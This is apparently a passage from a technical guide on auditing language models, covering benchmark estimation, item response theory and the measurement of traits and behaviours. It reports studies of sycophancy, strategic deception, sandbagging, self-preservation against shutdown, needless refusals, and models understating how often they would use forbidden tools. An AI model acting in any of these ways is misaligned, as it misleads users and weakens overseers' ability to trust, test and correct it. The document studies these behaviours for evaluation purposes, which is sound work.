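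A bias can keep its direction from one model to the next while its size and form change. The preference for founders from elite universities appeared in all 16 of Facchini's runs, which covered models from five developers, but its size and form varied. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders only slightly more often than others but gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 percentage points more often, but the difference in the amount fell to about €9,000. An auditor who relied on the old profile would have predicted the direction of the bias correctly but looked for it in how much founders received rather than in who was funded.

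In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) tested this more broadly. They retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to effect size against release date and compared the September 2026 value with the original. They counted a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

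By that measure, 44% of the findings had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had become stronger. Most had expired or clearly weakened within 15 months of publication. Many of the expired findings concerned failures that newer models no longer make, such as miscounting letters or inventing references. Six of the 11 findings about sycophancy and deception had also expired. Preferences and habits of judgement lasted longer, including models' tendency to favour their own writing when acting as judges.

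Queen and Zou compared different models, so their figures don't measure how long a profile of one fixed model lasts. They also chose well-known findings, and developers have a reason to fix well-known failures, so less famous behaviours may last longer. But the results suggest that an auditor should not apply a model's profile to its successor without new measurements, especially for error rates.

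Models choose random numbers unevenly, and this is one of the three findings that became stronger. Questions about random numbers should therefore remain useful for telling models apart, although the auditor will need new reference answers for each version.

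## Estimating how often a model is right

Counting right answers is a slow way to measure a new model's accuracy, since even a margin of error of ten points can take about 100 random questions. But most test questions come from benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, and earlier models have usually answered the same questions. An auditor can use the earlier models' results to estimate the new model's accuracy with fewer questions.

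### Most models find the same questions hard

Suppose a new model answers 12 of 20 questions correctly. A plain average puts its accuracy on the whole benchmark at 60%, but this ignores how earlier models did on the same questions. If they did much worse on those 20 than on the rest of the benchmark, the new model's overall accuracy is probably above 60%, and if they did much better, it is probably below.

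The adjustment only works if the questions that were hard for earlier models are also hard for the new one. This is largely true. *CogGym* (2026), which tests models on published experiments about human cognition, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to do well and badly on the same experiments. On some experiments, though, one model closely matched people's answers while the other was near chance.

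*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated the difficulty of questions from 12 models' answers, then repeated the estimate 12 times, leaving out a different model each time. The new estimates had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the original ones on every benchmark. This is partly expected, because each new estimate used 11 of the same 12 models. The result doesn't show that answers from a model trained in a new way would give similar estimates.

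### Item response theory

Item response theory, which testing organisations use for exams such as the SAT, turns this agreement into a formula:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the ability of the model, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply success depends on ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 1.5, a model one unit above the difficulty has an 82% chance and a model two units above has a 95% chance.

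*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the method in two phases, calibration and testing. In calibration, many earlier models answer every question, and a program finds the values of a and b that best fit the pattern of right and wrong answers. In testing, the auditor keeps those values fixed and estimates only θ for the new model, which takes far fewer answers than estimating thousands of numbers. The predicted accuracy on the whole benchmark is the average of P over all its questions.

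The information that one question gives about θ is a²P(1 − P). The standard error of θ is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so it depends on which questions the auditor asks. With a = 1.5:

| Chance of a correct answer | Information per question | Standard error of θ after 20 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.563 | 0.30 |
| 98% | 0.044 | 1.07 |

One unit of θ is often set to the standard deviation of ability among the calibration models. A standard error of 0.30 is then small enough to place a new model among them, while one of 1.07 is as large as the typical spread between them. The auditor would need about 255 of the easy questions to match the precision of 20 medium ones, because they could have predicted nearly all of the model's answers to the easy ones.

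A 50% chance from the formula mostly means that the model will answer about half of the questions at that difficulty correctly, not that it will answer the same question correctly half the time. On most of NinjaHawk's candidate questions, for example, Opus 5.5 was either always right or always wrong. The auditor therefore needs to ask 20 different questions rather than one question 20 times.

To see what this does for an accuracy estimate, imagine a large benchmark on which the model's true accuracy is 50%. Its difficulties lie evenly between three units below the model's ability and three units above, and every question has a = 1.5. Twenty questions then give the following precision:

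| Choice of questions | Method of scoring | Standard error of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Share answered correctly | 11 points |
| Random | Item response theory | 7 points |
| Those with a 50% chance of a correct answer | Item response theory | 5 points |

The 20 chosen questions are as informative as about 106 random ones scored in the ordinary way. All of the gain comes from differences in difficulty, so if every question in the benchmark were equally hard, item response theory would give the same 11 points as counting. The example assumes that the auditor knows a and b exactly and that one ability explains all the answers, so real gains are usually smaller.

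### Choosing the next question from the last answer

The auditor doesn't know in advance which questions a new model has an even chance of answering correctly. Adaptive testing therefore starts with a question of medium difficulty. After each answer, the auditor re-estimates θ and asks whichever remaining question gives the most information at the new estimate.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied the theory to 192 models and eight benchmarks, which cover compliance with harmful requests, needless refusals and truthfulness. About ten adaptively chosen questions were enough to recover the scores on several of the benchmarks, at 1–3% of the usual cost. The method therefore works for some behaviours besides factual accuracy, provided many other models have already been tested on the same benchmark.

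Questions of medium difficulty for current models don't stay that way for long. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, was designed so that models available in August 2026 would score between 47% and 75%. By 14 October, only 29 of the 108 models on the public board were in that range. Another 22 were above it, and the best scored 91.6%. The test still separated the models well, and a question's difficulty needn't change when models improve. But an auditor needs harder questions to measure a stronger model precisely.

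### Reduced benchmarks

*tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method that cut MMLU from about 14,000 questions to 100. The researchers fitted a version of item response theory, with several abilities instead of one, to the answers of 395 models. They grouped questions with similar difficulty and demands into 100 clusters and kept one question from each. The estimate of a new model's accuracy combines its answers to those 100 questions, weighted by cluster size, with the theory's predictions for the questions it wasn't asked.

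The average error was about two percentage points. For a model with 60% accuracy, a plain average over 100 random questions would be off by about four points. The error stayed at about two points when Maia Polo and colleagues calibrated on the older three quarters of the models and tested on the newest quarter. However, those newest models all came out within about three weeks. The researchers warned that the method could fail after a rapid rise in ability, or on a model that answers hard questions but fails easy ones.

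Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) ran a harder test in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, comparing 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models per benchmark and no more than 50 questions per new model. When the new models were similar to the earlier ones, a simple method outperformed most of the others. It picks questions at random and predicts the full score from the answers, using a regression fitted to the earlier models' results. Its average error was 37% lower than that of a plain average over the same number of questions. Choosing questions cleverly therefore seems to matter less than knowing how the answers relate to the full score.

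When Zhang and colleagues calibrated on weaker models and tested on stronger ones, most methods did no better than the plain average. One exception predicts the new model's result on every question, then corrects the total by the average error of those predictions on the questions the model was asked. It beat the plain average modestly, and its advantage shrank as the gap between the new models and the earlier ones grew.

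This fits the good results on newer models in *tinyBenchmarks*. A model released a few weeks after the calibration models is probably similar to some of them, but a model much stronger than all of them may not be. The auditor should therefore check how much stronger the new model is, as well as how much newer.

Later methods aim to use less data from earlier models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) reviews several, including Scales++, which chooses questions by the mental skills they require and needs no results from earlier models. Scales++ cuts the cost of testing 18-fold, with an average error of 2.9%. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) compares the new model's replies with stored replies from earlier models, even if those models answered different questions. Its experiments use as few as one question per task.

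### From one subject to another

An auditor could save more by predicting a model's accuracy in subjects that it hasn't been tested on at all. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, about 23% of the possible combinations. Their program, BenchPress, fills in the missing ones. It first converts each percentage score s to log(s/(100 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%, and puts all the benchmarks on a common scale. It then predicts the score of a model m on a benchmark b as:

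predicted score = overall average + offset of m + offset of b + u·v

The two offsets measure how far the model and the benchmark are from the overall average. The model has a pair of numbers, u, and the benchmark has a pair, v. Their product adjusts for strengths in particular areas. The program then converts the prediction back to a percentage.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress on 27 newer models, using only data from before each model's release and five of its own scores. The median error on the remaining scores was 4.83 points, so accuracy in some subjects helps predict accuracy in others, even for newer models. However, each of the five scores came from a whole benchmark, which takes many more answers than a small sample provides. If an auditor estimated each score from 20 random questions, those estimates could have standard errors of 11 points.

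The prediction works because a few underlying factors account for most of the differences between models. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's data, the first factor is general capability, and all 133 benchmarks are positively related to it. The second separates benchmarks for coding and long documents from those for competition mathematics and web search. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

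Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that two factors explain over 90% of the variance in benchmark scores, but that figure comes from small tables in which every model had every score. The table with the most benchmarks had 13, but only six models, and two factors can explain much of the variance in any table with six models. Better evidence comes from hiding known scores and predicting them. The predictions were most accurate with two factors and got worse with more.

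Such figures can also overstate how well one subject predicts another among current models. Older models are worse at almost everything, so mixing old and new models makes all subjects look closely related. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) therefore compared models from the same period. One factor explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Four models are too few to establish a decline, though one would make sense if reasoning training improved mathematics much more than factual recall. Krakauer also found almost no correlation (0.04) between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

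BenchPress is less reliable when the new model has few similar predecessors or when few models have been tested on the benchmark. General capability is also a poorer guide to some kinds of reliability. The five benchmarks most weakly related to the first factor included a safety benchmark and FACTS Grounding, which tests whether answers stick to a supplied document. An auditor who wants to know how often a medical assistant adds claims that aren't in a patient's file should test that directly, even if the assistant is very good at mathematics.

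### Why one correct answer is weak evidence

Even an unreliable model usually answers correctly, so a correct answer is weak evidence of reliability. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model is right 98% or 90% of the time. One correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of 98% by only 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09. Ten correct answers in a row multiply them by about 2.3, while a single wrong answer divides them by five.

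An average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Suppose two models are both right 97% of the time, but one always fails the same 3% of questions, while the other has a 3% chance of failing any question each time it is asked. If each model has to answer a question correctly four times in a row, the first succeeds on 97% of questions and the second on about 89%. Asking each question once can't distinguish the two models, so measuring consistency requires asking the same questions repeatedly.

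*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the consistency of 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When the models had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, the average score of those five fell to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%.

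The same five models scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so their failures were not due to a lack of ability. Across all 18 models, the lenient score exceeded the strict one by 7.6 to 80.1 points. A single successful demonstration is therefore a very poor guide to whether a model can do a task every day without supervision.

The exam contains more difficult cases than everyday use would, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a prompt that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries. These figures are therefore not error rates for ordinary easy questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text, so the results may be too pessimistic for a service that handles only text.

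### Choosing 20 to 100 questions

An auditor with a limited budget can combine these methods as follows:

1. Collect several hundred questions of the kind that matters, with checked answers. If possible, also collect earlier models' answers to each question, including some from recent models at least as strong as the one under test.
2. Draw 20 questions at random for a rough estimate or 100 for a better one. If the questions cover several topics, draw from each in proportion to its importance.
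3. Ask each question once, with the system prompt and settings that users will have.
4. Report the share of correct answers with a Wilson interval. For 16 out of 20, the interval runs from 58% to 92%. For 82 out of 100, it runs from 73% to 88%.
5. If there are records from earlier models, use them to calculate an adjusted estimate as well. To find its margin of error, leave the newest and strongest models out of the calibration, predict their accuracy from the same questions, and see how far off the predictions are. If the new model seems much stronger than all the earlier ones, rely on the plain average.
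6. If consistency matters, write three variants of each of ten questions and ask all 40 prompts four times. Report the share of the ten families with no errors separately from the average accuracy. Even if all ten pass, the Wilson interval for that share goes down to 72%.
7. Record the model version, date, settings and method of choosing questions, along with the earlier models behind any adjusted estimate.

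## Judging values from a few answers

Traits such as empathy and caution have no answer key, unlike chemistry questions. To measure one, an auditor has to decide which replies show it and then count how often the model gives them. Asking the model to describe itself is easier, but its description predicts its behavior poorly.

### Turning a trait into a count

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned personality questionnaires into situational judgement tests, which describe a realistic dilemma and ask what to do. They began with 260 statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, such as "I am quick to express an opinion". People who fill in these questionnaires rate how far they agree with each statement. The researchers then worked as follows:

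1. They dropped statements that cannot become advice, such as one about sweating when anxious, and reworded the other 161 as recommendations. A statement about trying to see things from the other side when upset became a recommendation that upset people do so.
2. A language model wrote 16 dilemmas for each recommendation. In one, the user's sister has lost her job and is late repaying $500, and the user asks whether to demand the money now or wait. One option fits the recommendation and the other goes against it.
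3. Three people checked each dilemma, and the researchers kept the 2,357 that all three approved.
4. Ten people, from a pool of 550, chose the better option in each dilemma.
5. Each of 25 models answered every dilemma 20 times at temperature 1, and another model sorted the replies by the option they recommended.

A model's rate for a trait is the share of its replies that recommend the option showing that trait. If 18 of 20 replies advise patience with the sister, the model's empathy rate for that dilemma is 90%.

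To check this procedure, the researchers deliberately paired some dilemmas with the wrong statements. Reviewers rejected 87% of these pairs, compared with 8% of the correctly matched pairs. The model that sorted the replies was right on all 100 that the researchers reviewed.

But the prompt also told the models to answer in at most two sentences and to recommend exactly one option. Without that instruction, most models often replied that both options were possible. The rates therefore describe what a model recommends when it has to choose. A model with a high rate of impulsive advice might give much less of it to users who haven't asked for a firm answer.

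### What the models chose

The models were far more decisive than the ten annotators. Even where the annotators were almost evenly split, a model usually gave the same recommendation in more than 90% of its replies. The models leaned in different directions on these dilemmas, so we can learn something about each model from its choices.

When at least eight of the ten annotators agreed, many models with fewer than 25 billion parameters matched the majority little more than half the time. The leading models did much better but still went against the majority in 15–20% of dilemmas where agreement was below 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 advised a manager to admit their own fear of layoffs to a panicking team, while 90% of annotators would have hidden it. Grok 4 told a user to book a trip to Iceland before checking their savings or work dates, but all ten annotators would have waited.

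Some of these disagreements may come from the small panels. If eight people out of ten prefer an option, the Wilson interval for the wider population runs from 49% to 94%, so a few of the panels' majorities may not hold in that population. Most annotators also lived in the United States or Britain.

### What models report about themselves

Taubenfeld and colleagues also asked the models to rate their agreement with the recommendations behind the dilemmas. They compared the ratings with the models' choices only in dilemmas where fewer than 70% of annotators agreed, because a model could get the others right by repeating a social norm.

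All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. These results aren't directly comparable, because the midpoint of a seven-point scale needn't correspond to a rate of 50%. Comparing models gives better evidence that self-ratings are unreliable, since models that rated themselves higher on a trait often did not show more of it in their choices. Ratings were no more reliable within a single model. For some traits, a model showed the trait less often in dilemmas that matched the statements it endorsed more strongly.

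Models' self-descriptions can follow a stable pattern and still not match their behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 240 statements written for language models and found five traits, including deference and verbosity. Averaging each model's answers over repeated runs produced almost the same five traits. But the paper also found a gap between the models' self-descriptions and their behaviour.

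### How far the result moves with the wording

If the answers to a questionnaire depended on the order of the questions, it would be of little use even for comparing self-descriptions. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, tested this with two standard personality questionnaires that use a five-point scale. They put the questions in 250 random orders and separately wrote 100 paraphrases of each. The temperature was 0 in most experiments, so almost all the variation in answers came from these changes.

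Changing only the order of the questions changed the answers. Larger models were more consistent, but even those with more than 400 billion weights had a standard deviation above 0.3 points per question. Rewriting the questions to suit a language model didn't reduce the variation, and letting models reason before answering usually increased it. Keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation made models below 50 billion weights much less consistent and larger ones more consistent, though only four models were in the larger group.

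A model that answered 4 nine times out of ten and 5 once would have a standard deviation of 0.3. That variation seems too small to support Tosato and colleagues' suggestion that models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour, especially as they measured only self-descriptions. But it matters to an auditor who asks the questions in only one wording and one order. At temperature 0, repeating the questionnaire would give nearly the same answers every time, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that there was almost no error.

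At that standard deviation, it takes about nine wordings or orders to estimate a model's average answer to one question to within 0.2 points, and about 35 to estimate it to within 0.1. For a less consistent model with a standard deviation of 1, it would take 96 to estimate the average to within 0.2.

### How many dilemmas a trait takes

For choices in dilemmas, the main problem is that the answer depends so much on the dilemma. Suppose a model recommends the same option 95% of the time in any one dilemma, and that option shows the trait in half of all dilemmas. The formula from the first section then gives these standard errors for the overall rate:

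| Dilemmas | Replies to each | Total replies | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 45 points |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 11 points |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 10 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.5 points |

Asking each of 20 dilemmas 20 times is hardly better than asking each one once. Getting the margin of error down to ten percentage points takes about 100 different dilemmas, and more if many of them test the same statement. The auditor should also vary the wording and the earlier conversation, since both can change the answer.

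That is about 100 dilemmas for one trait, and an auditor may care about dozens of traits. As with accuracy, results from earlier models can reduce the number needed. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* used 25 chosen questions to measure how strictly a model refuses, 25 for truthfulness and 25 for its handling of harm that depends on context. On models left out of the calibration, the typical errors were 4.7, 4.1 and 6.5 percentage points, respectively. Random sets of 25, scored with the same calibration, had only somewhat larger errors of 6.2, 4.8 and 6.7 points.

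Measuring one trait and inferring the others would take even less work, but this works only if models that are good in one respect tend to be good in the rest.

### One factor behind 37 behaviours

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty, sycophancy, privacy, power-seeking and resistance to manipulation. Many scenarios run over several turns and put the model under increasing pressure. In one, a user wants help polishing a pitch for a subscription business that spends $150 to win a customer who pays $60 in total. If the model objects, the user points out that Uber lost money for years, and then mentions having already raised $2 million for an earlier company. A judge model scored each conversation from 1 (failure) to 5 (exemplary behaviour).

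The models' average scores ranged from 2.92 for Mistral Large 3 to 4.66 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Across the 24 models, 95.3% of the correlations between pairs of behaviours were positive, and the mean correlation was 0.54. Petrova and Burden then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The first combination accounted for 60.2% of the variance, and the next for only 7.8%. They call the first a general alignment factor and compare it to general intelligence in people.

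A behaviour's loading is its correlation with this factor. Avoiding strategic deception had a loading of 0.963 and sycophancy 0.885, but two behaviours were only weakly correlated with it. One was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, which had a loading of 0.232. The models averaged 4.83 out of 5 on sandbagging, so there was little variation for the factor to explain.

The only negative loading was −0.113, for self-preservation. Petrova and Burden read it as a sign that models with better general alignment preserve themselves less. However, in their example rubric, a model that supports keeping its own kill switch scores 5, so a negative loading would mean that the better-aligned models were slightly less accepting of shutdown. With 24 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.49 to 0.30, so the sign may be due to chance. Either way, a model's honesty is almost no help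 in predicting its self-preservation score.

### What a correlation of 0.54 is worth

If two traits have a correlation of r, knowing the first reduces the variance in the second by a fraction r² and multiplies its standard deviation by √(1 − r²). For r = 0.54, the variance falls by 29% but the standard deviation falls by only 16%. If models' rates on the second trait had a standard deviation of 20 points, learning the first trait would reduce the auditor's uncertainty to about 17 points.

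The last column below gives the chance that a model one standard deviation better than average on the first trait is also better than average on the second, assuming both traits follow a bell curve.

| Correlation | Variance removed | Spread narrowed by | Chance of being above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.23 | 5% | 3% | 59% |
| 0.54 | 29% | 16% | 74% |
| 0.80 | 64% | 40% | 91% |
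| 0.94 | 88% | 66% | 99.7% |

Halving the spread requires a correlation of at least 0.87, which some pairs of behaviours reach. The highest correlation in the study, 0.936, was between deception and boundary erosion, which concerns resisting requests that gradually become inappropriate.

For an average pair of traits, a few direct questions about the second trait reduce uncertainty about it as much as its correlation with the first does. Suppose the second trait is a yes-or-no behaviour whose rate averages 50% across models, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Two direct answers, on different prompts, reduce the expected variance by 28%, about the same as knowing the first trait perfectly. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the same reduction takes ten answers. An auditor who can ask about the second trait should therefore nearly always do so, and reserve the correlation for traits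 that are hard to test.

The 0.54 is also an average over many pairs. For one pair with that correlation among 24 models, the 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.77. Each behaviour's score came from an average of about 24 scenarios, so an auditor who judges the first trait from five replies will predict the second less accurately than the table suggests.

### Whether the factor is real

Claude Opus 4.5 scored all 37 behaviours in the main study. If it gave higher scores to answers with a careful, courteous tone, a model with that tone would gain on every behaviour, and the correlations would rise even if the underlying behaviours were unrelated.

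Petrova and Burden compared the judge's scores with those of human raters and other judge models. The scores correlated at 0.84 with the human raters' on 50 conversations, and at 0.77 and 0.72 with those of judges from OpenAI and Google on about 450. The judge also didn't favour Claude models. These results are good reasons to trust the scores as a measure of overall quality, but they don't rule out a general impression that affects every score and that people and other judge models might share. Even when their scores agreed, the judge and the human raters seldom ticked the same faults, as one would expect if both were partly scoring an impression. Repeating the factor analysis with a different judge for each behaviour could test this.

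Another limit is that with only 24 models, a second factor of moderate size could easily go unnoticed. The 60.2% is still far beyond chance, since the largest component in random data with 24 models and 37 behaviours would account for up to about 14% of the variance. The models also came from only nine developers, and models from the same developer have similar strengths and weaknesses, so they provide less evidence than 24 unrelated models would.

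Petrova and Burden argue that several indicators, including an internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.978, point to a single factor. But the alpha adds little evidence for a single factor, because 37 behaviours with a mean correlation of 0.54 will have an alpha of 0.98 whatever the reason they correlate.

The factor also correlated with general capability, at 0.72 across the 19 models with a published capability index. This corresponds to 52% of the variance, but the 95% interval for the correlation is wide, from 0.39 to 0.88. Mixing weak and strong models makes different measures look related, as it does with accuracy in different subjects.

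This matters because an auditor usually knows roughly how capable a model is. If all the behaviours loaded equally on the general factor, and capability affected them only through that factor, the correlation between two behaviours among equally capable models would be about 0.36. Knowing one behaviour would then remove 13% of the variance in the other and reduce its standard deviation by 7%.

### Other tests, other factors

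The single factor disappears with a different set of behaviours. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* analysed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks, most of them scored by separate judges. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted the data badly, while three explained 77%. The three factors were strictness of refusal, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness had a correlation of only 0.01, so a model's refusals gave almost no information about whether it would repeat common falsehoods.

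Needless refusal is probably one reason for the difference. Models that refused harmful requests more often also more often refused harmless requests that looked harmful, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.77 in absolute value. Petrova and Burden didn't directly measure needless refusal among their 37 behaviours, so this trade-off couldn't appear in their results.

Using different judges for different benchmarks can also produce factors that come from the scoring. The two benchmarks behind the contextual-harm factor are the only two scored by a program that looks for fixed phrases, which may partly explain why their scores correlate.

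The number of factors seems to depend on how varied the behaviours are. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) looked only at refusals and found that one factor covered many kinds of harm. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) studied a wider range of traits in prompted and retrained versions of three models and found three factors. An auditor can therefore infer one kind of refusal from another with some confidence, but has much less reason to infer honesty from refusals.

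### Agreement and flattery

A trait with a single name may be several traits. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) studied three behaviours inside open-weight models: agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. If a user thinks 18 − 12 is 5, a model that would otherwise answer 6 might call the user brilliant and still answer 6, or answer 5 without any praise.

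For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the model's internal activity over replies that showed the behaviour and over replies that didn't. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and adding it to the activity while the model writes should strengthen the behaviour. If agreement and praise came from one mechanism, strengthening one would also strengthen the other.

Each direction mostly changed only its own behaviour. In Qwen3-30B, the direction for false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average, and no other behaviour by more than about one point. The direction for praise changed praise by 9.3 points and the others by less than half a point. The effects were less separate in Llama 3.1 8B, where changing praise by 38.8 points also changed another behaviour by 7.9 points.

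Most of these tests used simple arithmetic and facts, and the researchers had themselves added the praise to the example replies. They found the same separation between true and false agreement on harder questions, but didn't test naturally occurring praise. The experiments show that the behaviours can change separately, but not that ordinary training changes them that way.

Differences inside a model may also be hard to see in its text. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) prompted a model to be sycophantic out of warmth, a wish for approval or fear of conflict. They could tell the three motives apart perfectly from the model's internal activity, but a judge reading only the replies was right 57.8% of the time. The three forms of sycophancy also shared a strong direction in that internal activity.

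### Why traits can be linked across models but separate within one

Someone who compares many cars may well find that those with better brakes also have better headlights, because some manufacturers spend more on every part. Within any one car, though, the two are separate systems, and replacing one does not change the other.

The same can be true of language models. A developer that trains hard against bad behaviour will probably reduce false agreement, flattery and deception together, even if each has its own mechanism. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that their factor may reflect developers applying similar training to many behaviours. Steering experiments can't rule that out, because they change one behaviour in a finished model, not how the model was trained.

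We can predict one trait from another without knowing why they go together, as long as the reason also applies to the model under test. It may not apply if the developer has trained the model to change only one of the traits. For example, after complaints like those about GPT-4o in 2025, a developer might train a model to stop agreeing with false claims. The model would then rarely agree with false claims in tests, and someone relying on the correlation across models would predict that it also flatters less, but the training may not have changed how much it flatters.

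The auditor should therefore test for flattery directly, with prompts likely to elicit it. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measured praise that was excessive given the quality of the user's contribution and the user's likely ability. By its automatic measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave such praise in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning, 1.3% about economics and 0.3% about chemistry. Human annotators found a smaller contrast, with 29.6% for moral reasoning and 5.7% for chemistry. At the automatic measure's rates, an auditor who asked 20 chemistry questions would see no excessive praise 94% of the time, while one who asked 20 moral reasoning questions would typically see about eight cases.

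## Predicting conduct in situations that were not sampled

Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of excessive praise in chemistry poorly predicted its rate in moral reasoning, and no auditor can test every subject. Some situations, such as a long task with tools and a customer who keeps pushing, are also slow and expensive to stage. An auditor can estimate a rate without sampling the situation by asking the model what it would do, extrapolating from its behaviour elsewhere, or looking at how other models behave in the same situation.

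*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared 15 ways of predicting how a model will behave in situations that were not sampled. The cross-model average, which is the mean behaviour of other models in the same situation, was the best by a wide margin, even though it uses no outputs from the model being tested.

### How the comparison worked

In this study, a condition is a kind of situation in which the researchers can measure the rate of a behaviour. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is one MMLU subject. The model answers 20 questions on the subject, and the user then insists that a different option is right. The rate of sycophancy is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons.

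Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama 3.3 70B how often it would give way, and it answered 0% for every subject. When it saw the exact questions and predicted its own result on each, its predictions had a correlation of 0.20 with its measured rates, compared with 0.37 for the average of the other models' rates.

The study repeated this comparison on nine evaluations with 12 model entries. Six entries were small or medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with reasoning on and off. A method's score was the correlation between its predicted rates and the measured rates across conditions, so it rewarded putting the conditions in the right order. A method that predicted half of every true rate would score a perfect 1, and one that predicted the same rate for every condition counted as 0.

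Even a perfect forecast can't correlate perfectly with rates measured on 20 questions. Blandfort and Pawar simulated repeated measurements of each model and calculated how strongly those measurements correlated. The square root of that correlation is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation to expect from a perfect forecast. If two simulated measurements correlate at 0.64, for example, the ceiling is 0.8. They dropped combinations of model and evaluation if the ceiling was below about 0.71 or the rates never varied, leaving 93 of 108. In nine of the 15 dropped combinations, the model never misbehaved in any test condition, so the results provide little evidence about the safest models.

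They chose the settings for each method on one set of conditions, wrote down their main claims, and then scored the predictions once on conditions they had set aside.

| Method | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| The model describes what it would do | 0.04 |
| The model describes what AI assistants in general would do | 0.16 |
| The model's behaviour in similar invented scenarios | 0.14 |
| The model predicts its rates from its own measured record | 0.19 |
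| An outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4) predicts them from the same record | 0.28 |
| The model predicts its own result on the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same, for AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Cross-model average | 0.53 |

The comparison favors the cross-model average, which uses other models' measured rates in exactly the conditions it predicts. Someone must already have tested those models there, whereas a self-description takes one question. Blandfort and Pawar treat the 0.53 as a measure of how much models have in common, not as a standard self-knowledge has to meet.

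### Why self-description does so badly

Part of the error in models' self-descriptions comes from flat denial. On PropensityBench, which tests whether a model under pressure will use a forbidden tool, every model gave the same denial every time. Self-descriptions put rates 19 percentage points too low on average, and 42 points too low on PropensityBench. In a separate check on the six smaller models, 72% of answers to "would you" questions were exactly 0. This fell to 49% when the researchers asked the same questions about a capable AI assistant instead. Models seem to state a policy when asked "would you", but give an estimate when asked about assistants in general.

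The models gave much the same answers when asked again, so random variation doesn't explain the low correlation. The bigger problem is that the answers are hardly specific to the model giving them. Models' predictions about themselves from the exact questions correlated 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. Models also predicted their own rates from their own record no better than they predicted other models' rates from those models' records. Larger models' self-descriptions were not detectably more accurate, although the interval (from 0.12 worse to 0.17 better) is consistent with a modest improvement.

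A different kind of prediction gave a similar ranking. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* fine-tuned three models towards each of 24 traits and measured the side effects on the other traits. Side effects in two of the models best predicted those in the third, with a correlation of 0.71. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 reached about 0.35, and Qwen3.5-9B's predictions about itself reached 0.23.

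Models do seem to know something about themselves when the question is narrower. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain each answer. Other models then predicted what the first model would say about a similar patient who differed in at most two features. With A₀ as their accuracy without the explanation and A₁ as their accuracy with it, the gain is

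(A₁ − A₀)/(1 − A₀)

which is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanation removes. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations written by a model from another family that had given the same answer were less useful, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so a small part of the gain does come from the model explaining itself.

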